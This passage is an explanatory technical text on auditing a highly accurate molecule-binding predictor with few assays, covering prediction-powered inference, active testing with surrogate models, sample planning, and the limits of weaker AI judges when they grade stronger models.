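Song and colleagues demonstrated the problem with records of 46,418 house prices. They estimated how price relates to income, night-time lighting and road length, after making the more expensive places 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the labelled sample. All the methods they tried gave biased results, including the one that used only labels, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

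Weighting can correct for uneven selection if selection depends only on features known for every case and the auditor knows each case's chance of selection. It can't if selection depends on the unknown result. This could happen if a laboratory started with a random list but gave up on molecules whose assays were hard to read, and those were mostly weak binders.

The model must also not have trained on the results that the laboratory uses to correct it. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so the rectifier will be too small and the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues trained a price model on 1,000 separate records plus the same 1,000 labels they later used for PPI. Their intervals for the effect of income should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but did so only 51% of the time. When they left those labels out of training, the PPI++ intervals contained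 it 89% of the time. Reusing the labels did no visible harm when the model also trained on 23,000 separate records.

A laboratory that also needs its assays for training can use *cross-prediction*, which Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2024. With 100 assays, it might form five groups of 20 and train five models, each on the 80 results outside one group. Each tested molecule gets its prediction from the one model not trained on its result, and each untested molecule gets the average of all five predictions. The laboratory must repeat every step that uses the results, including choosing features and settings, separately for each model.

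Cross-prediction helps only if the models it trains predict well. In the housing study, five-fold cross-prediction from three weak features gave intervals about as wide as those from labels alone, and sometimes wider. Adding a feature closely related to price made them much narrower. Another drawback for an audit is that the rectifier measures the errors of the five temporary models. If the laboratory then trains a final model on all 100 results, it has no unused assays left to test that model.

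### Very small samples and very good models

Another drawback of PPI++ is that the auditor has to estimate λ from the same few assays. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proved that PPI++ is never less precise than using the assays alone, but their proof holds only as the number of assays grows without limit. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens with a finite number.

For bell-shaped data and an unlimited supply of predictions, they found that PPI++ improves on the assays alone only if the absolute correlation between predictions and assay results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 assays and 0.10 for 100. With useless predictions, PPI++ multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/(n − 1), an increase of about 1% for 100 assays, so a laboratory with that many assays risks very little precision by trying it.

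Misleading confidence intervals are a more serious problem. The usual procedure picks the λ that minimizes the variance in the sample, then reports that minimum as if λ had been known beforehand. Mani and colleagues show that the resulting variance estimate is always lower than the estimate for the assays alone, even when the true variance is higher. On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than the intervals from labels alone. This happened even though the correlation in those data was 0.81, far above the threshold.

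Their remedy is to split the assays in half, choose λ on each half, apply it to the other, and average the two estimates. This removes the bias from reusing the data, but the correlation now has to exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.14 for 100 assays. On the AlphaFold data, the split version needed at least 20 labels to beat the plain average.

The usual PPI interval can fail when the model is very accurate, because the sample may contain no errors. The quick interval for an error rate can fail for the same reason. Suppose the model errs on 1% of molecules and all its errors are false alarms, so that it predicts 21% binders when 20% bind. A sample of 100 assays has a 37% chance of revealing no errors. The rectifier and its estimated variance are then both zero, and with λ = 1 the laboratory reports an interval of about 20.2% to 21.8%, which excludes the true value of 20%.

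The exact 95% bound avoids this, because it still allows an error rate of up to 2.95% after 100 error-free assays. The share of binders in the pool is then within about 3 points of the predicted share, so it lies between 18% and 24%. This 6-point range is much wider than the false interval, but narrower than the 16-point range that the assays alone would typically give. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide versions of PPI that don't depend on large-sample approximations.

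### Planning the number of assays

Before paying for assays, a laboratory can use the effective-sample-size formula to work out how many it needs. Chen and colleagues do this for a test of whether an average differs from a reference value. As in the comparison of the model with an expert, 80% power requires the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors, so the laboratory looks for the smallest n that makes the standard error small enough.

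Suppose an auditor wants to show that more than 15% of the molecules in a pool bind, and the true share is 20%. The estimate needs a standard error of 0.05/2.8, or about 1.8 percentage points. That requires 503 assays if the auditor uses assays alone, or 140 if the auditor also uses the model's predictions for the rest of the pool. When untested molecules greatly outnumber tested ones, the second number can be approximated by multiplying the first by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and assay results. Here that gives 135.

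Chen and colleagues tried their formula on three medical datasets, fitting several prediction models to each. The table shows how many labels they needed with the model that saved the most labels.

| Quantity estimated | Unlabelled cases | ρ² | Labels alone | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in share between two pancreatic cell types | 500 | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 2,000 | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
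| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 10,000 | under 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

For the pancreatic cells, the shortcut would have given about 16 labels, but the real number is 306. There were only 500 unlabelled cells, and even perfect predictions for them could not have replaced all the labels. The melanoma model was reasonably good at ranking images by risk, but it saved hardly any labels because only 1.8% of the images showed a melanoma.

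The formula is least reliable below about 25 labels. In one simulation with 20 labels and a model that was right on 95% of each class, it overstated the power by about 10%. The formula also requires a guess at ρ before the audit. For binding, this means guessing the share of binders, which is what the laboratory wants to find out. A small pilot sample can provide a rough value. If the guess is too optimistic, the laboratory will buy too few assays and get a wider interval than planned, but the interval will still be valid if the random sample is reasonably large.

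## How does active testing choose which experiments to run?

Random sampling does not use what the laboratory knows about where the model tends to fail. Suppose a chemist can divide the 10,000 molecules into 1,000 hard ones, which look unlike the model's training data, and 9,000 easy ones. The model is wrong on 41% of the hard molecules and 1% of the easy ones. That makes 410 + 90 = 500 errors, so the overall error rate is still 5%. In *active testing*, the auditor uses this knowledge to decide which experiments to run, then corrects the estimate to account for some molecules being more likely to be tested than others.

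### Splitting the budget between groups

The simplest version is *stratified sampling*. The auditor draws a separate random sample from each group and weights each group's error rate by its share of the pool:

estimated risk = 0.1 × (error rate in the hard sample) + 0.9 × (error rate in the easy sample).

With h assays on hard molecules and e on easy ones, the variance of this estimate is

0.1² × 0.41 × 0.59/h + 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99/e.

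The hard group needs extra assays because its results vary more, but the easy group is nine times as large. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes the classical solution, *Neyman allocation*, which minimizes the variance of the estimate for a fixed budget by assigning assays to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. Here the products are 1,000 × 0.492 = 492 and 9,000 × 0.0995 = 896, so about 35 of the 100 assays go to hard molecules and 65 to easy ones.

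| How the auditor spends 100 assays | Standard error (points) | Equivalent random assays |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 2.2 | 100 |
| 10 hard, 90 easy | 1.8 | 144 |
| 35 hard, 65 easy | 1.4 | 247 |
| 82 hard, 18 easy | 2.2 | 100 |

Even the 10/90 split, which matches the group sizes, beats random sampling because it prevents the sample from containing too many or too few hard molecules by chance. Assigning too many assays to the hard group eliminates the entire gain, since the remaining 18 assays provide little information about the 9,000 molecules in the other group.

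The auditor has to guess the standard deviations before seeing any results. If the model actually erred on 5% of each of the chemist's groups, the 35/65 split would estimate the error rate only as precisely as 78 random assays. *TS-Neyman* proposes updating the allocation as results arrive. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that the method's performance varied across image-recognition datasets. On one dataset, the predicted chance of a correct answer barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so Neyman allocation hardly differed from a split by group size. On another, it assigned too few labels where the model seemed almost certain to be right, although results there varied considerably. On a third, a set of car photographs, it brought a large gain.

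A smaller standard error doesn't necessarily make the model easier to certify. Suppose 14 of the 35 hard predictions tested are wrong and none of the 65 easy ones are. Exact upper bounds on the two groups' error rates, each with a 2.5% risk of being too low, are 57.9% and 5.5%. Combined, they give an upper bound of 10.8% on the overall error rate, slightly worse than the 10.2% from a random sample with 5 errors. Sharper ways of combining the groups would lower this bound, but the easy group would still need enough assays to rule out a moderate error rate.

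### Weighting each result

With the 35/65 split, the auditor will find about 15 errors in 100 assays, so the plain average would be 15%, three times the true rate. Any method that tests likely errors more often has this bias.

*Importance sampling* corrects the bias one molecule at a time, so the auditor no longer needs groups. Let N be the number of molecules in the whole pool, and let q be the probability of picking a given molecule on one draw. The auditor divides the molecule's loss by N × q, which is how many times likelier the pick was than under random sampling. Averaged over all possible picks, the result is

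Σ q × loss/(N × q) = Σ loss/N,

which is the true risk. The probabilities cancel, whatever they were, as long as every molecule with a loss had some chance of selection.

If 35% of the draws go to the hard group, each hard molecule is 3.5 times as likely to come up as under random sampling, so its result gets a weight of 1/3.5, or 0.29. Each easy molecule gets a weight of 1.38. After weighting, the 14.35 hard errors and 0.65 easy errors the auditor expects count as 4.1 and 0.9, for a total of 5 in 100.

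Uneven sampling can also help find rare disasters. In the earlier example, a random sample of 100 molecules had about a 90% chance of missing all ten dangerous ones. If a chemist could narrow the list to 200 molecules that included all ten, assaying 50 of those at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous molecule.

### Letting a surrogate model choose

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, replaced the chemist with a *surrogate model*, a second model that estimates where the audited one is likely to be wrong. They combined it with the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had introduced for training models. LURE adapts importance sampling to a pool in which nobody tests the same molecule twice. For n assays, the estimate is

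(1/n) × Σ v_m × L_m,

where L_m is the loss on the m-th molecule tested and v_m is its weight:

v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1].

Here q_m is the probability that the auditor picked that molecule from the N − m + 1 still untested. If every untested molecule was equally likely to be picked, the term in square brackets is zero and the weight is 1. A molecule ten times more likely to be picked than average gets a weight of about 0.1, and one ten times less likely gets about 10. If the auditor tests the whole pool, N − n is zero, every weight is 1, and the estimate exactly equals the true risk.

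The audit runs as follows:

1. The auditor collects the model's prediction for every molecule in the pool and trains a surrogate on whatever assay results already exist.
2. For each untested molecule, the auditor calculates the expected loss according to the surrogate. With a right-or-wrong loss, this is the surrogate's probability that the model's answer is wrong.
3. The auditor divides these expected losses by their total to get selection probabilities, and raises any that are too close to zero.
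4. The auditor draws one molecule with these probabilities, assays it, and records its loss and weight.
5. The auditor can retrain the surrogate with the new result, then returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. The average of the weighted losses is the estimate.

The draw in step 4 has to be random. If the auditor always tested the molecule whose prediction was most likely to be wrong, the other molecules would have no chance of selection, and no weight could correct for that.

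If the model predicts a number, such as binding strength, the natural loss is the squared error. The expected loss is then the squared gap between the model's prediction and the surrogate's, plus the variance of the surrogate's prediction. Active testing is therefore more likely to choose molecules for which the two predictions differ widely or the surrogate's prediction is uncertain.

Selecting experiments in proportion to expected loss is not optimal for right-or-wrong losses, although Kossen and colleagues present it as the best possible rule. Suppose the surrogate assigns every molecule its group's error rate. The rule then makes each hard molecule 41 times as likely to be drawn as an easy one, so 82% of the draws go to the hard group and the standard error returns to 2.2 points. If the surrogate's error probabilities are accurate on average, this rule never beats random sampling for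 a right-or-wrong loss in a large pool. The variance is smallest when the selection probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss, which for a right-or-wrong loss is the square root of the error probability. That sends about 42% of the draws to the hard group and gives a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The two rules agree if the surrogate predicts every loss exactly. A single assay would then give the exact risk, which Kossen and colleagues confirmed by letting the sampling depend on the true losses. In their realistic image-recognition tests, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on the simpler datasets, and about half as many on the hardest. They measured precision by the median squared error over many repeated audits, which hardly changes if a few audits have very large errors.

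The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model, but it doesn't have to be more accurate. For one neural network trained on only 250 clothing images, using the network's own uncertainty to pick test images gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a simpler model built from many decision trees.

### Replacing the missing results

LURE has the drawback that an early assay keeps the weight it got from a poorly trained surrogate, even after the surrogate improves. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, avoided weights altogether. An *active surrogate estimator* (ASE) is the surrogate's expected loss averaged over the entire pool:

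(1/N) × Σ (expected loss according to the surrogate).

The assay results affect the estimate only by training the surrogate. One result can therefore change the expected losses of many similar molecules, and the auditor doesn't need to randomize the choice of experiments. The 2022 method picks the case whose result should improve the surrogate most, giving more weight to cases that could add a lot to the risk. In tests on image classifiers, it gave more precise estimates than LURE with the same number of labels.

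ASE does not correct for a mistaken surrogate. If the surrogate predicted an error rate of 0.2% for easy molecules instead of 1%, and was right about the hard ones, the estimate would be 4.3% instead of 5%. With LURE, the same mistake would make the estimate noisier but would not bias it. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) makes the same criticism of ASE, but says it can work well with very few labels.

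### A small model guiding tests of a large one

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation when the models are large. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by giving the surrogate 50 labelled examples in its prompt and leaving it unchanged for the whole audit. Their main target was the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, and one of their surrogates was the 7-billion-parameter version.

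The models classified sentences, for example as positive or negative film reviews. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the target gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake raised the loss much more than a hesitant one. The researchers already had all the labels, in pools of 2,200 to 10,000 sentences, so they could measure each estimate's error.

The audits covered four tasks and four targets (the 7B and 70B models, each with and without examples in the prompt), with both sizes of model used as surrogates. Across all these combinations and budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing reduced the squared error of the risk estimate by a median of 32% compared with random testing. With that reduction, 100 actively chosen labels give about the same squared error as 147 random ones.

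The results were less consistent when the small surrogate was used to evaluate the large target. The table shows the change in squared error at 100 labels, calculated from the values Berrada and colleagues report. It includes MMLU, a harder test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with prompts that contained only five examples.

| Task | 70B target without examples | 70B target with examples |
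|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | −30% | −38% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | −51% | −13% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | −28% | +25% |
| Hate speech | −26% | +14% |
| MMLU | +29% | +23% |

On the first four tasks, the large model with examples was right 90% to 96% of the time, which makes it the closest match to the molecule model. The small surrogate improved the audit on two of these tasks and made it worse on the other two. The correlation between the surrogate's expected loss and the large model's actual loss was 0.39 on financial news, where the gain was largest, and −0.03 on subjectivity, where active testing did worst. A surrogate can classify about 90% of the sentences correctly, as this one did, and still fail to predict which ones a better model gets wrong.

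On MMLU, the small surrogate answered only 42% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Berrada and colleagues call its failure graceful because the estimates still improved with more labels and stayed fairly close to those from random testing. Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model from a different family, answered 53% correctly without examples and 58% with them. As a surrogate for the large model with examples, it reduced the squared error by 17% at 100 labels, but this advantage disappeared by 300.

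A larger surrogate usually helped, but it failed conspicuously on film reviews, and the researchers traced that failure to wrong labels. They also found LURE more reliable than ASE in this setting. If the surrogate stays fixed, ASE gives the same estimate no matter how many labels the auditor collects.

An auditor normally runs only one audit and can't compare its estimate with the truth, so Berrada and colleagues proposed a way to judge the estimate's precision from a single run. The auditor draws a new set of the same size, with replacement, from the weighted losses and averages it, repeating this 1,000 times. The auditor then uses the variance of those averages to estimate the squared error. This standard technique is called the *bootstrap*, but the usual theory doesn't cover it here because each choice of test can depend on earlier tests.

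The paper's introduction reports that approximate 95% intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time. Its experimental section reports about 94% for most runs once they had at least 100 labels. Below 100 labels, the error estimates were often poor, so a laboratory with 100 assays would use them all before it could rely on this check.

### Combining active testing with prediction-powered inference

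Active testing can also help when the laboratory wants to know the share of binders instead of the model's error rate. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses the medical statisticians' version of PPI, which divides each tested molecule's prediction error, Y − f, by its probability of selection, π. The method gives some molecules a higher π than others, whereas ordinary PPI gives every molecule the same π.

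Zrnic and Candès show that the best π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of the prediction. Since nobody knows that error in advance, they estimate it from the model's stated uncertainty or train another model to predict it. They then compared the method with PPI on the same predictions, so that the only difference was the choice of cases to label:

- For approval ratings from an American election survey, it needed about 25% fewer labels.
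- For the relationship between age and income in census data, it needed over 60% fewer.
- For the AlphaFold data on protein disorder, it needed 20% to 25% fewer.

The saving on the AlphaFold data was over 75% compared with using labels alone, so most of it came from having predictions at all. Active selection did worse than PPI in one test, where the researchers had trained the survey model on only ten responses. When they retrained the model after every 100 new responses, active selection again beat PPI, saving about 30% to 35%.

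The same construction works for the model's error rate if Y is the loss and f is the surrogate's estimate of it. If the surrogate correctly estimates that the two groups of molecules have error rates of 41% and 1%, the standard error is 1.4 points, the same as for the best stratified sample. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* similarly builds on LURE by using predictions for the entire pool and correcting the estimate with the measured results.

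These methods take the number of experiments as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, ask how to divide a budget between a cheap rating and an expensive one. If all cases have the same chance of an expensive rating, the best value for that chance is

√[(cheap cost/expensive cost) × E/(V − E)],

where E is the mean squared difference between the two ratings and V is the variance of the expensive one. In the PPI example, the prediction plays the part of the cheap rating, with E = 0.05 and V = 0.16. If a prediction costs a thousandth of an assay, the laboratory should assay about 2% of the molecules for which it buys predictions. When E is nearly as large as V or larger, the cheap rating isn't worth using and the whole budget should go to assays.

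The best active policy gives each case a chance of an expensive rating proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between its cheap and expensive ratings. Above some threshold, it always buys the expensive rating. In simulations, this policy gained most when the cheap rating was accurate on average, when it was much cheaper than the expensive one, and when its errors were concentrated in recognisable cases. Unlike PPI, active testing relies on the last condition, because if the cheap rating is equally likely to be wrong for every molecule, there is no basis for choosing which ones to test.

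With yes-or-no answers, the first and last conditions conflict, because a rating that is nearly always right has little variation in its errors. This also happened in the real data. One task was to estimate how often people would prefer answers from the language model GPT-4 to those from Claude 2.1, with one AI system as the cheap judge and another as the expensive one. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would need. On the full set of comparisons, though, most of this saving came from using cheap ratings at all, and choosing cases actively added little. It added more when the researchers kept only the quarter of cases with the lowest estimated uncertainty and the quarter with the highest.

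The researchers took that experiment's settings from earlier comparisons of other models. When they had no such data, they first bought 200 expensive ratings, twice the laboratory's entire budget, to estimate the settings.

### When the surrogate is confidently wrong

The most dangerous errors for an active audit are those the surrogate shares with the model. Suppose 100 of the model's 500 errors belong to one chemical family, and the surrogate confidently gives the same wrong answers. Each molecule in that family is then only a hundredth as likely to be selected as it would be under random sampling.

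A random sample of 100 would contain one of these molecules on average, while the active sample contains 0.01. About 99 audits in 100 therefore miss the family altogether, and their estimated error rates centre on 4%. The remaining audit finds one of the errors and gives it a weight of about 99, which pushes the estimated error rate above 100%. The average over all possible audits is still 5%, so the estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is at least 10 points. The bootstrap won't reveal this problem, because it only resamples losses that the audit has already found.

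Using several different surrogates makes such errors less likely. When Kossen and colleagues tested an image classifier on 100 kinds of object, the classifier's own uncertainty underestimated some losses by orders of magnitude. A group of separately trained networks caught most of these confident mistakes, but it would have missed any that all the networks shared.

The auditor can limit the damage by choosing some of the molecules at random. If the auditor makes a share τ of the picks without using the surrogate, no molecule's chance of selection falls below τ times its chance under random sampling, so no weight rises above about 1/τ. The table shows the effect on the misjudged family. Its last column uses the hard and easy groups from the start of the section to show what is lost by picking some molecules at random when the auditor's information is good.

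| Share of random picks | Weight of an error in the family | Chance of finding at least one | Value of 100 assays when the groups are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 1% | 247 random assays |
| 10% | 9 | 10% | 246 |
| 50% | 2 | 40% | 225 |
| 100% | 1 | 63% | 144 |

The last row is still worth 144 because the auditor keeps the groups and divides the assays among them by size alone. Choosing half the assays at random loses very little precision when the information is good. When the information is bad, the random half keeps the standard error for a model with a 5% error rate below about 3.1 points, however wrong the surrogate is, compared with 2.2 points for fully random sampling.

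Most of the methods already include some protection of this kind. Zrnic and Candès mix in 50% random picks by default when they retrain the model during the audit. Otherwise, they use past data, if available, to set the share. Berrada and colleagues raise every selection probability to at least a tenth of its value under random sampling. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, found that trusting a classifier's own probabilities led to overconfidence, so they moved each one a tenth of the way towards 50%. A stated error probability of zero, for example, becomes 5%.

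Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture according to how reliable the uncertainty estimates are. They report that the estimate is never less precise than one from random sampling, and that it usually beats standard active inference when the uncertainty estimates are good. But the guarantee covers only precision, so the sample can still miss a particular family of errors. Even a fully random sample of 100 would miss the family in this example 37% of the time.

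## How much do cheap checkers help when the model is better than all of them?

To estimate the model's error rate more precisely without buying more assays, the laboratory needs a cheap guess at whether each prediction is right. A chemist, a language model or an older program could supply one. But if the model is a superhuman predictor, all of these are by definition less accurate than the model.

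In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) worked out how much such a checker, or *judge*, can contribute. The *true score* of a prediction is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average true score is the model's accuracy. The *proxy score* is the 1 or 0 that the judge gives the same prediction. In a yes-or-no task, the judge can answer the question itself and give a 1 whenever its answer matches the model's.

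The *sample efficiency factor* is the effective sample size divided by the number of experiments run. With a factor of 1.5, 100 experiments count as 150.

The main theorem covers a judge that is right about the model's predictions at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right about the molecules. Such a judge can at most halve the number of experiments needed, however many proxy scores the laboratory collects.

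The table applies this to the model that is right on 95% of 10,000 molecules. "Independent" means that the judge is equally likely to be wrong whether the model is right or wrong.

| Judge | What 100 random assays count as |
|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 111 |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 133 |
| 95% accurate, independent errors | 180 |
| 99% accurate, independent errors | 536 |
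| 90% accurate, wrong wherever the model is wrong | 100 |

The 90% judge disagrees with the model on 1,400 molecules, but the model is wrong on only 450 of them. The squared correlation between true and proxy scores, ρ², is about 0.25 for this judge and about 0.45 for the 95% judge.

### Why the limit is two

The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that for yes-or-no scores and random experiments, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than PPI++, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. The factor therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for large samples by a different method.

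They then look for the largest ρ² that a judge can reach without being more accurate than the model. The best such judge flags every one of the model's errors, so all its mistakes are false alarms. In the example, a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 500 mistakes, so the best one flags 1,000 molecules, 500 of which the model got wrong. The model is right about all 9,000 unflagged molecules, but each flagged one still has a 50% chance of being an error.

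The variance that remains is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, compared with 0.0475 without the judge. This gives ρ² = 1 − 0.025/0.0475, or 0.47, and a factor of 1.9. For a model with accuracy b and an equally accurate judge of this kind,

ρ² = (2b − 1)/(2b),

which approaches one half as b approaches 1.

The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε < 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. A judge with 99% accuracy makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model with 95% accuracy, so its limit is 10, but it only reaches 5.4 if the two make errors independently.

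Shared errors are much worse. The last judge in the table gives the same wrong answer as the model on all 500 of the model's errors and makes 500 other mistakes, so it flags only molecules that the model got right. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no model is right wherever its judge is right, and the judge is right more than half the time, the factor can't exceed 1.125.

Under the theorem, a judge can't help by more than a factor of two if its *agreement*, the share of the model's predictions that it scores correctly, is lower than the model's accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, agreement equals the judge's own accuracy. With more than two possible answers, agreement can be higher than the judge's accuracy, because a judge with the wrong answer still correctly marks the model wrong when the model gives a different wrong answer. The limit therefore doesn't cover every judge that is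 less accurate than the model.

Suppose each molecule has many possible answers, and a 94% accurate judge is wrong on all 500 molecules the model gets wrong, plus 100 others, but never gives the same wrong answer as the model. It flags the 600 molecules where it disagrees with the model, and 500 of them are real model errors. Its flags agree with the truth on 99% of molecules, and 100 assays give about as precise an estimate as 540 would without the judge. A weak judge might therefore help more in auditing a model that predicts structures or quantities than one that makes yes-or-no predictions, as long as the judge and the model tend to make different errors.

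### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A laboratory that relies on proxy scores instead of assays can rank its models in reverse order. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 molecules. Model A is wrong on 500 of those 1,000, model B is wrong on 200, and neither makes other mistakes, so model A is 95% accurate and model B is 98% accurate.

The judge's answers match model A's on 9,000 molecules where both are right and 500 where both are wrong, so model A gets an average proxy score of 95%. Model B gets 92%. A model's score drops each time it corrects an error it shares with the judge, so a perfect model would get 90% and a copy of the judge would get 100%.

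Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the answers are yes or no and every model is right whenever the judge is. They cite earlier research suggesting that real classifiers come close to meeting the second condition, since the better of two is usually right on most of the cases that the worse one gets right.

High agreement doesn't prevent the judge from misranking models. The judge scores 90% of the predictions correctly for both models. For model A, it wrongly approves 500 predictions and wrongly rejects 500, so its mistakes cancel out. For model B, it wrongly approves 200 and wrongly rejects 800, which lowers B's score by six points. In general, a judge with agreement r can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction, so its ranking is only certain to be right for models more than 2(1 − r) apart, or 20 percentage points at 90% agreement.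 To be sure of ranking two models correctly when they differ by two points, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

Low agreement can be harmless if the judge's errors are unrelated to the models' errors. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that answered 60% of multiple-choice questions correctly and gave a random wrong answer to the rest. It preserved the ranking of the models almost perfectly.

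A judge's agreement with the truth also doesn't reliably predict how many assays it will save. If the model is right on 95% of molecules, a judge that approves every prediction has 95% agreement but saves no assays. A judge that rejects a random 5% of predictions has 90.5% agreement, and its average score equals the model's true accuracy, but it saves no assays either because its rejections are unrelated to the model's errors.

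A better measure is *balanced agreement*, the average of the share of right predictions that the judge approves and the share of wrong predictions that it rejects. Both of these useless judges score 50%, the value at which ρ² is zero. Balanced agreement is hard to measure when the model is good, because a hundred random assays include only about five wrong predictions on which to test the judge.

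### Results on benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues studied both problems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the questions, judged the more accurate Claude Sonnet and several invented models made by correcting a share of Claude's wrong answers. They built this setting to resemble the theorem's, and it illustrated the reversal. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged the ten best models on a public leaderboard from July 2024. It scrambled their order badly but didn't fully reverse it.

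In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues asked nine language models to mark free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (41% against 51%).

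The two formats are not strictly comparable, but all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

Dorner and colleagues used the correlation between true and proxy scores to calculate the largest factor by which judges could reduce the amount of ground truth needed. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judging six models, the factor was often well below 2 and exceeded 2 only when the leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, where the theorem would allow a larger factor.

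Dorner and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4's choices match the experts' about 85% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge of six models, the effective sample size came close to doubling in some cases but never did. These gains are best cases, since they assume unlimited proxy scores and the ideal weight on them. In earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the effective sample size rarely rose by more than 50% and never doubled.

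A judge can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. For MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the evaluated model's answer. This improved the factor for every model, but the factor stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

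The theorem for probabilities is weaker because it covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased estimate. It applies after the judge's probabilities are adjusted so that, for example, 70% of the predictions given a 70% chance of being right are right. It also assumes that the average probability the judge gives to the actual outcome is no higher than the model's accuracy, b. The judge's mean squared error is then at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing this by the variance of the true scores, b(1 − b), shows that at least 1/(2b) of the variance is unexplained, so ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2b), the same limit as for yes-or-no scores.

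### Estimating binders and grading the model

A better model saves more assays when the laboratory is estimating what share of molecules bind, because the savings come from the model's own predictions. If the laboratory is instead estimating the model's error rate, the savings come from the judge, and a fixed judge becomes less useful as the model improves. The table assumes that 20% of molecules bind, that the model is equally accurate on binders and non-binders, and that the judge is 90% accurate with independent errors.

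| Model's accuracy | What 100 assays count as for the share of binders | What 100 assays count as for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 136 | 211 |
| 90% | 211 | 163 |
| 95% | 363 | 133 |
| 99% | 1,430 | 107 |

This judge wrongly rejects a tenth of the model's correct predictions, however good the model is. Out of 10,000 predictions from a model that is 80% accurate, the judge rejects 2,600, of which 1,800 are wrong. If the model is 99% accurate, the judge rejects 1,080, of which only 90 are wrong.

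A better model's error rate is still easier to estimate in absolute terms, because its losses vary less. For the 99%-accurate model, the standard error with the judge's help is about 1 percentage point. But the model's error rate is only 1%, so the laboratory could hardly tell it from a model that errs twice as often.

### Combining several judges

The limit applies to whatever produces the proxy score, including a panel of judges. If three judges are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, their majority vote is 97.2% accurate. That is better than the model, and 100 assays would then be about as informative as 250 assays without the panel.

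Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one implies the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

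The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth only about two votes by the same measure.

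People can answer the questions in these tasks, and some items are ambiguous, so the numbers may not apply to molecules. But models that predict binding often learn from the same public measurements, which gives them a similar reason to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes. The tables' assumption that judges are independent is therefore probably optimistic.

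### Choosing which predictions to test

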